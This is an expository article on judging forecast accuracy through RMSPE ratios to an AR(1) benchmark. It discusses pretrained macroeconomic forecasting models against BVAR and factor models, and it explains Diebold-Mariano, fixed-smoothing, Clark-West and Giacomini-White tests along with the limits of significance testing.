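Two of the models, the Bayesian vector autoregression (BVAR) and the dynamic factor model (DFM), are standard in economics. The BVAR forecasts all the series jointly and pulls its many coefficients toward simple values. The DFM adds a few common components to an autoregression. The other three models, Chronos-2, Moirai2-Small and MACROCAST, are pretrained. The first two are general-purpose models used as released, and MACROCAST is the paper's own. The table shows the median ratio of each model's RMSPE to the AR(1)'s across all the series.

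| Horizon (months) | BVAR | DFM | Chronos-2 | Moirai2-Small | MACROCAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.007 | 0.977 | 0.952 | 0.984 | 0.959* |
| 1 | 0.991 | 0.979 | 0.977 | 0.983 | 0.971* |
| 3 | 1.017 | 1.004 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| 6 | 1.013 | 1.005 | 0.992 | 1.002 | 0.992 |
| 9 | 1.019 | 1.004 | 0.998 | 1.001 | 0.995 |
| 12 | 1.029 | 1.007 | 0.996 | 1.003 | 0.995 |

### Rows, columns and single series

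In the MACROCAST column, the typical improvement over the AR(1) shrinks from about 3% at one month to 0.5% at twelve months. Ratios to an AR(1) usually approach one at long horizons, so this alone doesn't indicate a fault in MACROCAST. The BVAR's median ratio rises above one, which suggests that estimating its extra coefficients adds more error than those coefficients remove.

In the one-month row, MACROCAST leads Chronos-2 by only 0.006. Medians cannot be re-based to a different benchmark, so this gap does not show how often one model beat the other. Finding that out requires comparing the two models directly on each series, and Carriero and colleagues report that MACROCAST won most of those comparisons.

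The medians also hide large differences between series.

| Model | Payroll employment, 1 month | 12 months | Unemployment rate, 1 month | 12 months | Federal funds rate, 1 month | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BVAR | 0.855 | 1.042 | 0.814 | 1.046 | 1.557 | 1.126 |
| DFM | 0.873 | 1.022 | 0.938 | 1.001 | 1.576 | 1.038 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.849 | 0.963 | 0.811 | 0.991 | 0.874 | 1.009 |
| Moirai2-Small | 0.807 | 1.009 | 0.817 | 1.036 | 0.896 | 1.099 |
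| MACROCAST | 0.747 | 0.900 | 0.958 | 1.001 | 0.863 | 0.989 |

MACROCAST's ratio for payroll employment is 0.747 at one month and 0.900 at twelve. The target is growth in a single month, so the second figure is for the twelfth month ahead, not the whole year. At one month, the other four models also beat the AR(1), by 13% to 19%, so the AR(1) is an easy benchmark for employment growth at short horizons. Dividing MACROCAST's one-month ratio by that of the next-best model, Moirai2-Small, gives 0.747/0.807, or 0.93. MACROCAST's RMSPE is therefore about 7% lower than Moirai2-Small's, compared with 25% lower than the AR(1)'s.

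The models rank very differently for the unemployment rate. Chronos-2 and the BVAR reduced the one-month error by about 19%, while MACROCAST reduced it by only 4%. Someone who needs unemployment forecasts should use the unemployment column rather than the overall median.

### The transformation behind each ratio

The BVAR's ratio of 1.557 for the federal funds rate means that its typical error was 56% larger than the AR(1)'s. But the models were forecasting the monthly change in the rate, because Carriero and colleagues differenced the series to make it stationary. They cite this transformation to explain why the result seems to contradict earlier research.

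Economists often put interest rates into a BVAR in levels, with a prior that each rate will stay where it is. Differencing removes the level, so the model cannot distinguish a rate stuck near zero from one that has paused at 5%. The rate barely moved for most of 2009 to 2015. An AR(1) fitted to the changes would have forecast almost no change and been almost exactly right, while a model that responds to more than 100 other series could have kept forecasting small moves that did not happen.

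The factor model's ratio of 1.576 fits this explanation, since the model also draws on the other series. But Carriero and colleagues did not run the BVAR on levels to check. The three pretrained models beat the AR(1) on the same differenced series, so differencing did not make the target unpredictable.

The transformation matters for prices too. Almost all the price series are second differences of logarithms, so the target is the change in monthly inflation from one month to the next. If monthly inflation varies randomly around a fixed mean, neighboring changes have a correlation of −0.5, because a high month raises one change and lowers the next. Changes two or more months apart are uncorrelated.

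An AR(1) fitted to these changes has a coefficient of −0.5. The data end in the month before the origin, so a one-month horizon is two steps beyond the last observation. If the AR(1) is iterated, it forecasts (−0.5)², or 0.25, of the latest change, although the best forecast is zero. With V as the variance of the changes, the AR(1)'s mean squared error is V(1 + 0.25²), and a constant forecast of zero has a ratio of

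$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.25^2}} = 0.970$$

At three months the same calculation gives 0.998. MACROCAST's actual medians for prices were 0.962 at one month and about 0.998 from three months on. At one month, all five models had medians between 0.95 and 0.98. When such different methods beat the benchmark by similar amounts, the most likely reason is a weakness in the benchmark.

Housing is the only group in which every series is a level, expressed in logarithms. Chronos-2's median ratio for housing falls from 0.884 at one month to 0.762 at twelve. Carriero and colleagues suggest that the AR(1) gets steadily worse at capturing housing activity's return to its mean. This is plausible, since a very persistent AR(1) behaves much like a random walk, and ratios against a random walk often fall as the horizon grows. They also acknowledge that Chronos-2 may have benefited from its broader training data.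 MACROCAST, whose training excluded later data, had a ratio of 0.921 at twelve months.

### Four summaries of the same 123 ratios

Carriero and colleagues summarize the ratios at each horizon in four ways, which answer different questions.

| Summary | MACROCAST, 1 month | MACROCAST, 12 months | BVAR, 1 month | BVAR, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median ratio | 0.971 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 1.029 |
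| Share of series below one | 86% | about 75% | 53% | 17% |
| Share significantly below one (10% level) | over 50% | 50% or less | 50% or less | 17% or less |
| Share above 1.10 | about 1% | very few | not given | about 25% |

The median ratio measures the size of a typical improvement. The share of ratios below one measures how widespread the improvements are, but a ratio of 0.999 counts the same as one of 0.75. At twelve months, MACROCAST beat the AR(1) on about three quarters of the series, usually by so little that a user might not notice.

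These two summaries are linked, because a median below one means that more than half the ratios are below one. According to the paper, only MACROCAST beat the AR(1) for most series at every horizon from one to twelve months. Chronos-2's median is below one at all six horizons in the table, so it also beat the AR(1) for most series at those horizons, and any horizon at which it failed to do so must be one that the table omits.

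The share significantly below one includes only the series whose improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, according to a Diebold–Mariano test. It is never larger than the share below one, and with about 300 origins it can be much smaller.

The spread of the ratios shows the risk of using one model for every series. At twelve months, about a quarter of the econometric models' ratios were above 1.10, and a few were above 1.5. The two general-purpose pretrained models had the largest gains, with ratios as low as 0.6 to 0.7 for some housing series, but also more failures than MACROCAST. An institution that wants one model for all 123 series might prefer MACROCAST's many small gains, while a housing economist would probably choose Chronos-2, unless leakage explains its results.

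The asterisks in the first table are majority-vote stars. Carriero and colleagues run a separate one-sided test for each series and give the median one star if more than half the series have a p-value below 0.10. For two stars, more than half must be below 0.05, and for three, below 0.01. The stars therefore show how widespread significant improvements are. They do not test whether the median is below one, whether the group as a whole improved, or whether MACROCAST is better than Chronos-2. Carriero and colleagues also warn that the rule is not a joint test and does not control the chance of false positives across a group.

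The star is also a poor guide to the size of an improvement. MACROCAST has a star for consumption and inventories at one month, where its median ratio is 0.998, while Chronos-2 has no star for housing at twelve months, where its median ratio is 0.762. The appendix lists only five evaluated series in the consumption and inventories group, so three significant results would be enough for a star there.

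Even for a single series, a smaller improvement can be significant when a larger one is not. For unemployment three months ahead, MACROCAST's ratio of 0.980 is significant at the 5% level, but Chronos-2's ratio of 0.974 is not significant at the 10% level. The test depends on how steady the improvement was as well as on its average size.

If a model were no better than the AR(1), about 10% of series would pass a correctly sized test at the 10% level by chance. A share of more than half is far above that, but many of the series move together. The ten housing series, for example, are starts and permits for the country and for four regions, so one period of lucky forecasts could make several significant at once.

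### When the gains occurred

A full-sample ratio is a weighted average of what happened in each period. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the ratios in successive periods, then

$$r^2 = w_1 r_1^2 + w_2 r_2^2 + \dots$$

where each weight w is that period's share of the benchmark's total squared error. Turbulent periods therefore count for much more than calm ones of the same length.

A ratio can mislead because it can change with the sample period. In their review, Stock and Watson cite their 1999 study of forecasts of US consumer price inflation one year ahead. A forecast based on unemployment had a ratio to the autoregression of 0.89 for 1970–1983 and 1.01 for 1984–1996.

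*Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?* (Stock and Watson, 2007) shows a larger reversal for the GDP price index. After conversion from mean squared errors, the unemployment-based forecast's four-quarter ratio was 0.94 for 1970–1983 and 1.22 for 1984–2004. The autoregression's errors were so much larger in the first period that those years contributed about 86% of its total squared error, although they made up only 40% of the quarters. The ratio for the two periods together is therefore about 0.98. A reader who saw only that number might choose the unemployment-based forecast, even though its RMSPE was 22% higher than the autoregression's in 1984–2004.

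The change after 1984 may partly reflect the choice of benchmark and chance. *Has U.S. Inflation Really Become Harder to Forecast?* found little change in accuracy when the benchmark was a noncausal autoregression, which relates inflation to both its past and future values. Stock and Watson's review cites Clark and McCracken's conclusion that much of the poor performance could be a statistical accident. Between 1990 and 2003 there were only 14 non-overlapping four-quarter errors.

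Stock and Watson also looked for a pattern in the successes. Phillips curve forecasts did better relative to their unobserved-components model when unemployment was more than 1.5 percentage points from its long-run trend, and worse when it was close to the trend. A forecaster could not simply have used this pattern to switch methods, because Stock and Watson estimated the trend using later data.

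Carriero and colleagues tracked when MACROCAST beat the AR(1) by recalculating the ratio each month from the previous twelve months of errors. This rolling ratio repeatedly crossed one for all five series they plotted. MACROCAST's clearest gains came around the 2001 recession and especially the 2008–2009 financial crisis. The AR(1) was hard to beat in the calm years of the mid-2000s and 2016–2019.

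For the federal funds rate, MACROCAST gained most of its advantage over the AR(1) during the rate cuts of 2008–2009, then did much worse than the AR(1) during the increases of 2022–2023. Its one-month ratio of 0.863 accurately summarizes the whole period but is a poor guide to how well MACROCAST will forecast when rates next rise.

Rolling ratios are noisy, however. If two methods are equally accurate, and their errors are independent from month to month but correlated at 0.95 between the methods, chance will typically move a 12-month ratio by about 9% in either direction. Some of the crossings in the plots are therefore probably due to chance.

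Giacomini and Rossi, in *Forecast Comparisons in Unstable Environments*, developed the fluctuation test to separate real changes from noise. It uses the loss differential d, the benchmark's squared error minus the model's at one origin. For each window of k consecutive origins, the test calculates

$$F = \frac{1}{\hat{\sigma}\sqrt{k}} \sum_{\text{window}} d$$

where σ̂ measures the variability of d over the whole sample, allowing for correlation over time. The evaluator takes the largest absolute value of F over all windows and compares it with a critical value that allows for the search. A large enough value means that the two methods were not equally accurate throughout.

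The fluctuation test can detect an advantage that later reverses, which an average over the full sample might miss, but it is less powerful if the advantage is constant. Windows as short as a tenth of the sample make its rate of false alarms unreliable. The 12-month windows in the MACROCAST plots cover only about 4% of the origins, so a fluctuation test would need longer windows, which would average the financial crisis together with the years around it. *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities* (Martins and Perron, 2015) instead suggests testing for shifts in the average loss differential.

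### One extreme episode

The pandemic was too short for the fluctuation test, but its forecast errors can be large enough to dominate a full-sample ratio. In the unemployment example used earlier to compare benchmarks, the random walk missed April 2020 by 10.4 percentage points. Its RMSPE of 0.824 over 185 origins implies a total squared error of about 126, and this one miss accounts for 108, or 86%. Without that month, the RMSPE would have been about 0.31. A model that missed April by the same amount but had a ratio of 0.80 over the remaining months would have a full-sample ratio of 0.97.

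An episode like this can also hide a real difference from a significance test. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli, in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, show that the Diebold–Mariano statistic approaches 1 or −1 when one loss differential is extremely large. Suppose one differential D dwarfs the rest of a sample of T. The average is then about D/T and the standard deviation about D/√T, so the test statistic is

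$$\sqrt{T} \times \frac{D/T}{D/\sqrt{T}} = 1$$

for a positive D of any size. This is too small to be significant at conventional levels, even if one method was consistently better in all the other periods.

This problem arose in forecasts of current-quarter US nominal GDP growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The Diebold–Mariano and fluctuation tests each favored the survey over a naive benchmark only when the pandemic quarters were excluded.

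Iacone and colleagues recommend leaving such brief episodes out of the main comparison, as Carriero and colleagues did. The ratio then describes only ordinary times and ordinary recessions. Forecasts matter most in a crisis, so the excluded months deserve their own line in the table, even if they are too few for a reliable ratio.

### Why absolute errors belong beside the ratios

A ratio can fall because the model improved or because the benchmark got worse. Stock and Watson's review reports the RMSPE of its benchmark, the unobserved-components model (UCSV), in each period, along with the ratios of the other methods to it, so readers can tell which happened. Multiplying a method's ratio by the benchmark's RMSPE gives that method's RMSPE. The results below are for consumer price inflation four quarters ahead, with RMSPEs in percentage points.

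| Period | UCSV's RMSPE | Autoregression's RMSPE | Unemployment-based forecast's RMSPE | Unemployment-based / autoregression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–1984 | 2.35 | 2.47 | 2.16 | 0.88 |
| 1985–1992 | 1.39 | 1.56 | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| 1993–2000 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1.24 |
| 2001–2007 | 1.05 | 1.46 | 1.43 | 0.98 |

The unemployment-based forecast had its smallest error in 1993–2000, when the ratio of its error to the autoregression's was worst. Inflation had become much less volatile, and the autoregression's error had fallen more than the forecast's. In 2001–2007 the forecast's error rose by almost two thirds, but the ratio improved from 1.24 to 0.98 because the autoregression's error doubled. Against the UCSV model, the ratio worsened from 1.28 to 1.36. Stock and Watson warn that apparent success can come from "a large denominator, not a small numerator".

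The inflation surge after the pandemic had similar effects. The Chicago Fed's *Forecasting Inflation During the Pandemic* (2025) found that mean absolute forecast errors, in percentage points, were about three times as large in 2020–2024 as before the pandemic. It reports similar results for policymakers' projections using root mean squared errors. The table compares two forecasts of inflation about one year ahead with forecasts by professionals.

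| Forecast and benchmark | Forecast's error, before | Forecast's error, after | Benchmark's error, before | Benchmark's error, after | Ratio, before | Ratio, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve policymakers / Survey of Professional Forecasters | 0.28 | 1.39 | 0.34 | 1.54 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Households in the Michigan survey / Blue Chip forecasters | 1.22 | 2.18 | 0.70 | 2.57 | 1.74 | 0.85 |

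The policymakers' ratio changed little, although their errors became five times as large. Their ratio also slightly overstates their relative accuracy, because they make their projections about a month after the survey.

The households' ratio halved because the professionals' error more than tripled, while the households' error rose by 79%. Households had expected higher inflation than professionals even before the pandemic, which could have helped them when inflation rose. But even after the Chicago Fed subtracted each group's average pre-pandemic error from its forecasts, the households' error was 2.48 points and the professionals' was 3.01.

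Carriero and colleagues' tables contain only ratios, so a reader cannot tell whether the BVAR's 56% larger error for the federal funds rate amounts to a few hundredths of a percentage point or enough to matter to a bond investor. In any single-series table, an extra row with the benchmark's RMSPE at each horizon would let readers multiply it by the ratios to get every model's RMSPE.

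## How much of one ratio is sampling error

A relative RMSPE comes from a limited number of forecasts, so part of its distance from one is due to chance. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* (Diebold, 2012) gives the example of two inflation forecasts, one from a survey and one from bond prices, with mean squared errors of 1.80 and 1.92. The survey's RMSPE relative to the bond forecast is 0.97. But even if the two were equally accurate in the long run, one would have a lower error in almost any sample. The Diebold–Mariano test, introduced in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (Diebold and Mariano, 1995), is the standard way to judge whether such a gap is larger than chance would produce.

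### The Diebold–Mariano test

With P forecasts at horizon h, the test has four steps.

1. Calculate the loss differential d (the benchmark's squared error minus the model's) at each origin.
2. Take the average, d̄. A positive average means that the relative RMSPE is below one.
3. Estimate the long-run variance of d, which allows for serial correlation:

$$\hat{\omega}^2 = \hat{\gamma}_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat{\gamma}_j$$

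4. Divide the average by its standard error:

$$\text{DM} = \frac{\bar{d}}{\hat{\omega}/\sqrt{P}}$$

In step 3, γ̂₀ is the sample variance of the loss differentials, and γ̂ⱼ is their sample covariance with their values j periods earlier. The sum stops at h − 1 because the error of an optimal h-step forecast consists only of shocks that arrive after the forecast origin, so errors from origins h or more periods apart share no shocks. If the two methods are equally accurate, DM approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 rejects equal accuracy at the 5% level.

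In small samples the test rejects too often. In 1997, David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed a correction that shrinks the statistic:

$$\text{DM}^* = \text{DM}\times\sqrt{\frac{P+1-2h+h(h-1)/P}{P}}$$

They also replaced the normal distribution with a t distribution with P − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails.

For the five inflation forecasts in the first example, the loss differentials are −0.08, 0.20, 0.28, 0.00 and 0.32. Their mean is 0.144 and their standard deviation is 0.157, so DM is √5 × 0.144/0.157, or 2.05, with a p-value of 0.04. The correction reduces the statistic to 1.83, and the t distribution with four degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.14. Five forecasts are too few for any test, but they show how easily a ratio, here 0.745, can appear significant in a small sample.

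The test assumes little about the forecasts. Their errors can be biased, non-normal and correlated between the two methods, and the evaluator does not need to know how either method produced its forecasts. However, *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) lists two conditions on the loss differential. It must be stationary, with a mean and variance that do not change over time, and its values far apart in time must be nearly unrelated.

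Diebold defends these conditions as a useful approximation. Two forecasters often miss the same unusual events, and the losses they share cancel in the difference. Diebold also recommends plotting the loss differential to look for trends and breaks. The test is equivalent to regressing the loss differential on a constant, with standard errors that allow for serial correlation. Adding a recession indicator to this regression shows whether the model's advantage depends on the business cycle.

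### An approximate interval for the ratio

An interval for the ratio shows how large or small the long-run improvement could be, which a p-value does not. A simple formula gives a rough interval.

Suppose that both methods' errors are normal with mean zero and constant variance, and independent from one origin to the next. Let c be the correlation between the two methods' errors at the same origin. The logarithm of each mean squared error then has a variance of about 2/P, and the two logarithms have a covariance of about 2c²/P. The log of the relative RMSPE is half the difference between them, so its variance is (2/P + 2/P − 4c²/P)/4, and its standard error is

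$$\text{SE}(\log r) \approx \sqrt{\frac{1-c^2}{P}}$$

With P = 100 and c = 0.9, the standard error of the log ratio is 0.044. For a ratio of 0.95, the 95% interval runs from 0.95 × e^(−0.085) = 0.87 to 0.95 × e^(0.085) = 1.03, so the model could be anywhere from 13% better than the benchmark to 3% worse. The table shows how the interval for the same ratio depends on the number of forecasts and the correlation.

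| Correlation of errors (c) | 50 forecasts | 100 forecasts | 300 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75–1.21 | 0.80–1.13 | 0.86–1.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.84–1.07 | 0.87–1.03 | 0.90–1.00 |
| 0.99 | 0.91–0.99 | 0.92–0.98 | 0.93–0.97 |

If the two methods' forecast errors have a correlation of c = 0.9, a ratio of 0.95 is significant at the 5% level only with about 280 forecasts, which is 23 years of monthly data or 70 years of quarterly data. At c = 0.99, about 30 forecasts are enough, because shocks affect both methods' errors almost equally and largely cancel out of the comparison.

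Published tables seldom include c, the correlation between the two forecasts' errors, but the ratio r is a reasonable guess for it. If the model makes the best use of everything in the benchmark's forecast, the benchmark's error equals the model's error plus a component uncorrelated with it, and c equals r. For a ratio of 0.95 and 100 forecasts, this guess gives an interval of 0.89 to 1.01.

The formula usually understates sampling error for economic data, because recessions and crises produce extreme errors more often than a normal distribution would. The variance of a log mean squared error is (κ − 1)/P, where κ is the kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. Normal errors have a kurtosis of 3, and a kurtosis of 6 makes the variance two and a half times as large.

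*ForeComp* compares the Survey of Professional Forecasters with an iterated autoregression for output growth one quarter ahead, over 90 quarters between 1985 and 2007. The survey's ratio to the autoregression was 0.925. With c = 0.9, the formula implies a p-value of 0.09, but the Diebold–Mariano test gave 0.44. The errors were probably less correlated than 0.9, extreme more often than a normal distribution implies, or correlated over time.

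A reader can convert a published p-value into an approximate interval for the ratio. A two-sided p-value of 0.44 corresponds to a test statistic of about 0.77. Dividing the log of 0.925 by 0.77 gives a standard error of about 0.10 and an interval of roughly 0.76 to 1.13. For the current quarter, the survey's ratio was 0.806 with a p-value of 0.02, which implies an interval of 0.67 to 0.97. These intervals are approximate because the test uses the difference between mean squared errors rather than the log of their ratio, but even a 19% improvement measured over 90 quarters leaves a wide range of plausible values.

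### Why overlapping forecasts contain less information

Monthly forecasts made 12 months ahead overlap. A forecast from January and one from February cover 11 of the same months, so an unexpected oil price rise in June will affect both errors.

Suppose that each h-step error is the sum of h independent shocks of equal size, as when a series is a random walk. Errors from origins j months apart share h − j shocks, so their correlation is 1 − j/h. For normal errors, the correlation between squared errors is the square of this. If the shocks to the two methods are correlated only within the same month, the same correlation applies to the loss differential. Serial correlation then multiplies the variance of its average by

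$$1 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\left(1-\frac{j}{h}\right)^2 = \frac{2h^2+1}{3h}$$

in a long sample. The table applies this factor to a ratio of 0.95 with P = 100 and c = 0.9.

| Horizon (months) | Variance multiplied by | Equivalent number of independent forecasts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100 | 0.87–1.03 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 47 | 0.84–1.08 |
| 6 | 4.1 | 25 | 0.80–1.13 |
| 12 | 8.0 | 12 | 0.75–1.21 |

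At a 12-month horizon, 100 overlapping forecasts contain about as much information as 12 independent ones. An evaluator who ignored the overlap would report an interval of 0.87 to 1.03 instead of 0.75 to 1.21. Adding origins within the same years, for example by forecasting weekly instead of monthly, would not help much because the new errors would contain mostly the same shocks.

The sum of 12 equal shocks is close to a worst case. It describes errors in forecasts of a price level, or of growth over a whole year, when monthly growth is hard to predict. If the target series is less persistent, older shocks fade before the target date and the forecast errors are less correlated with each other. For an AR(1) series with φ = 0.5, the factor at 12 months is only about 1.7. Two ratios at the same horizon and with the same number of forecasts can therefore have very different margins of error.

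### Small samples and fixed-smoothing tests

Overlap also makes the test less reliable. At 12 months, the long-run variance includes 11 estimated covariances, each based on a short and noisy sample. The variance estimate can be negative, in which case the test statistic can't be calculated.

*Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) shows that the variance estimate in the Diebold-Mariano test is often negative when there are few forecasts. In simulations of six-step-ahead forecasts, it was negative about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and over 40% of the time with eight. The paper cites four published studies that used the test with fewer than 25 forecasts at horizons of six or more periods. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, but a two-sided test then rejects equal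 accuracy every time the estimate is negative.

One solution is to give less weight to covariances at longer lags. The Bartlett method uses weights that decline steadily to zero over M lags, which ensures the estimate is not negative. But the estimate is still noisy, and comparing the statistic with 1.96 doesn't account for that noise.

Fixed-smoothing methods calculate critical values that take this noise into account. For the Bartlett method, the 5% critical value depends on b = M/P, the number of lags as a share of the sample:

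$$1.96 + 2.97b + 0.42b^2 - 0.53b^3$$

With 40 forecasts and six lags, this is 2.41 instead of 1.96.

In 2020, Laura Coroneo and Fabrizio Iacone recommended this approach for forecast comparisons, along with an alternative that uses the periodogram. The periodogram splits the variation in the loss differential into cycles of different lengths. Slow cycles matter most for the uncertainty of an average because they do not cancel within the sample. The method therefore estimates the long-run variance from the m slowest cycles, where m is the cube root of P rounded down. It then compares the statistic with a t distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. With 40 forecasts, m is 3 and the critical value is 2.45. Harvey and colleagues found that this test performed best overall for forecasts more than one step ahead.

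These methods can change the conclusion. Coroneo and Iacone compared the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a random walk, and *ForeComp* replicates their results. Each decade has 40 forecasts of current-quarter output growth.

| Period | Standard statistic (5% critical value 1.96) | Bartlett statistic (2.41) | Periodogram statistic (2.45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–1996 | 3.61 | 3.92 | 4.01 |
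| 1997–2006 | 2.27 | 2.28 | 2.04 |
| 2007–2016 | 2.79 | 2.19 | 1.98 |

The standard test rejects equal accuracy in all three decades. The fixed-smoothing tests reject it at the 5% level in the first decade but only at the 10% level in the other two, so the survey was probably more accurate, but the evidence is weaker than the standard test suggests. *ForeComp* recommends following the fixed-smoothing results when the tests disagree. In its simulations with 75 forecasts made 12 steps ahead, the standard test wrongly rejected equal accuracy about 16% of the time, compared with about 5% for the fixed-smoothing tests.

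The test result still depends on the number of lags. For 2007–2016, the Bartlett version with adjusted critical values rejects equal accuracy with one, two or three lags, but not with more. An evaluator should choose M by a fixed rule before running the test, and ideally report whether other choices change the result.

### When the benchmark is a special case of the model

A further problem arises when the models are nested, meaning that the larger model reduces to the benchmark when some of its coefficients are set to zero. A typical case is a Phillips curve regression that adds unemployment to an autoregression. An AR(1) is not a special case of MACROCAST, so comparing the two avoids this problem.

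Suppose the extra predictors in the larger model are useless, so their true coefficients are zero. Estimating those coefficients still increases the model's expected forecast error. With five extra predictors and 100 observations, its expected relative RMSPE is about √1.05, or 1.025. A ratio of 1.00 would therefore be weak evidence that the predictors contain some useful information.

The usual distribution of the Diebold–Mariano statistic also fails in a test of whether the true coefficients are zero. If they are, forecasts made with the true coefficients are identical, so the loss differential is zero at every origin and has no variance. Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, explain that the standard theory requires this variance to be positive.

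In 2007, Todd Clark and Kenneth West proposed a simple adjustment. Write the benchmark's forecast as f with subscript b and the model's as f with subscript m. The model's error equals the benchmark's error minus the difference between the forecasts, so

$$d = e_b^2 - e_m^2 = 2e_b(f_m-f_b) - (f_m-f_b)^2$$

If the extra predictors are useless, nothing in them can predict the benchmark's error, and the product 2e_b(f_m − f_b) averages about zero. The squared difference between the forecasts is positive, however, which pulls the average loss differential below zero. The Clark–West test adds this squared difference back:

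$$d^{\,\text{CW}} = e_b^2 - \left[e_m^2-(f_m-f_b)^2\right] = 2e_b(f_m-f_b)$$

For a 5% test, the evaluator divides the average of the adjusted differentials by its standard error and rejects the null hypothesis if the result is above 1.645. The test is one-sided because useful predictors can only raise the average.

The normal critical value is approximate, and Clark and McCracken describe how to get a better one by simulation. The evaluator generates artificial data in which the extra predictors have no effect, recalculates the test statistic, and repeats this many times. The result is significant at the 5% level if the actual statistic exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

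A model can pass the Clark–West test without reducing the error. Suppose the benchmark and the model both have an RMSPE of exactly 1.00, and the squared difference between their forecasts averages 0.05. The average adjusted differential is then 0.05. With 300 independent one-step forecasts, its standard error is about 0.026, so the statistic is about 1.9, which is significant even though the relative RMSPE is one.

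This can happen because the adjusted differential is twice the quantity that Harvey and colleagues use to test whether combining two forecasts would improve on the benchmark alone. In the example, the model's forecast is no better than the benchmark's, but an average of the two would probably be better than either. A significant Clark–West statistic is therefore evidence that the predictors are informative, but not that the forecaster should switch to the larger model.

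Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White addressed the decision to switch in a 2006 paper. The null hypothesis of their test is that the two methods, as the forecaster uses them, have equal expected loss, including the loss from estimation error. The basic form of the test uses Diebold and Mariano's statistic without adjustment. The table shows how the two hypotheses differ for five extra predictors and 100 observations, ignoring the benchmark's estimation error.

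| Reduction in mean squared error if the coefficients were known | Expected ratio with estimated coefficients | Clark–West null: predictors are useless | Giacomini–White null: methods are equally accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.025 | True | False, benchmark is better |
| 2% | 1.014 | False | False, benchmark is better |
| 4.8% | 1.000 | False | True |
| 10% | 0.972 | False | False, model is better |

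In the second row, an economist who wants to know whether unemployment helps to explain future inflation should reject the Clark–West null, but a central bank that wants the smaller error should keep the benchmark. Clark and McCracken simulated a similar case, forecasting changes in US inflation with an index of economic activity. With 100 observations for estimation and 100 forecasts, the coefficient on the index had to be about 0.12 just to offset the error from estimating it. When they set the coefficient at the break-even level and used 300 forecasts, the test rejected in 49% of runs with critical values for the hypothesis of no predictive content. With critical values simulated for equal accuracy in practice, it rejected in 11%, close to the intended 10%.

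The theory behind the Giacomini–White test requires a rolling window of limited length, because in an expanding window the estimation error gradually disappears and the larger model eventually regains any advantage it has. A more general version of the test also checks whether information available at the forecast origin, such as the previous loss differential, can predict which method will do better next.

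Neither test fully accounts for data revisions. Clark and McCracken warn that if revisions correct measurement noise, the usual statistics for nested models can grow without limit even when the extra predictors are useless. Evaluations with real-time data may therefore need different critical values.

### Do significance tests lead to better forecasts?

Kunst (2003), in *Testing for Relative Predictive Accuracy*, argues that forecasters should not use such tests to choose a model. A forecaster has to pick one of the available models, and using a more complex one usually does little harm, so there is no reason to require strong evidence before abandoning the simple one. Kunst also finds it implausible that two different approximations to a complicated economy would be exactly equally accurate. When the test fails to reject this hypothesis, it doesn't tell the forecaster which model to use.

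In *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, Costantini and Kunst (2018) checked whether significance testing improves the choice between forecasting models. They simulated series of 50 or 100 observations from an ARMA(1,1), which adds part of the previous shock to an AR(1). For each series, they compared the forecasts of an estimated AR(1) and an estimated ARMA(1,1) over the second half of the sample. One strategy chose the model with the lower mean squared error. Other strategies chose the ARMA(1,1) only if it also passed a significance test at the 5% level. They then scored each strategy by how well its chosen model forecast the next observation.

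In samples of this size, the simpler AR(1) forecast better over a sizable range of processes for which the ARMA(1,1) was the true model, because estimating the larger model adds error. Even so, requiring a significant result before choosing the ARMA(1,1) made forecasts worse over much of the range of processes. The Diebold–Mariano test with normal critical values and the Giacomini–White test did worst, because they kept the AR(1) even when the shock it neglects was important.

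A Diebold–Mariano test with simulated critical values did improve the choice in one situation, when there were 50 observations and the process was close to an AR(1). With 100 observations, most of this benefit disappeared. The AIC, which uses the full sample and needs no test period, did about as well as this test and was much quicker to calculate.

A second experiment, with more complicated processes and two models, neither a special case of the other, gave less clear results. The AIC did best in about a third of cases, about as often as the normal Diebold–Mariano test and the Giacomini–White test. The Diebold–Mariano test with simulated critical values was the worst strategy for most of the processes. Those values were simulated on the assumption that one of the two models was true, and usually neither was.

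These experiments are good evidence against requiring significance at the 5% level before adopting a model that takes no extra resources to use. They are less relevant when the new model takes many more resources, or when its developers tried many versions and published the best. The simulated processes also never changed, unlike real economies. Kunst acknowledged in 2003 that favoring simple models may sometimes improve forecasts. Whether or not the interval includes 1, it helps readers of a published table judge how much of an improvement is likely to last.

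### Diebold's objection to testing models out of sample

Diebold and Mariano designed their test to compare forecasts, but much of the later literature uses it to compare models in pseudo-out-of-sample evaluations. Diebold argues that these evaluations waste data by splitting the sample. For nested linear regressions with normal errors, the most powerful test is the ordinary F-test, which compares how well the two models fit the full sample. For other comparisons, the AIC and BIC also use all the data.

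Hansen and Timmermann show in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics* that out-of-sample comparisons of regression models are equivalent to tests of simple hypotheses about the coefficients, which conventional methods could test with greater power. Diebold adds that researchers who split the sample can try several split dates and report the most favorable result.

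In their reply *Comment*, Hansen and Timmermann (2015) defend out-of-sample tests as a protection against data mining, or trying many models until one appears to work. On average, adding k useless predictors to a regression lowers the sum of squared errors in the estimation sample by k times the error variance and raises it by the same amount on new data. Out-of-sample tests therefore put a useless model at a disadvantage.

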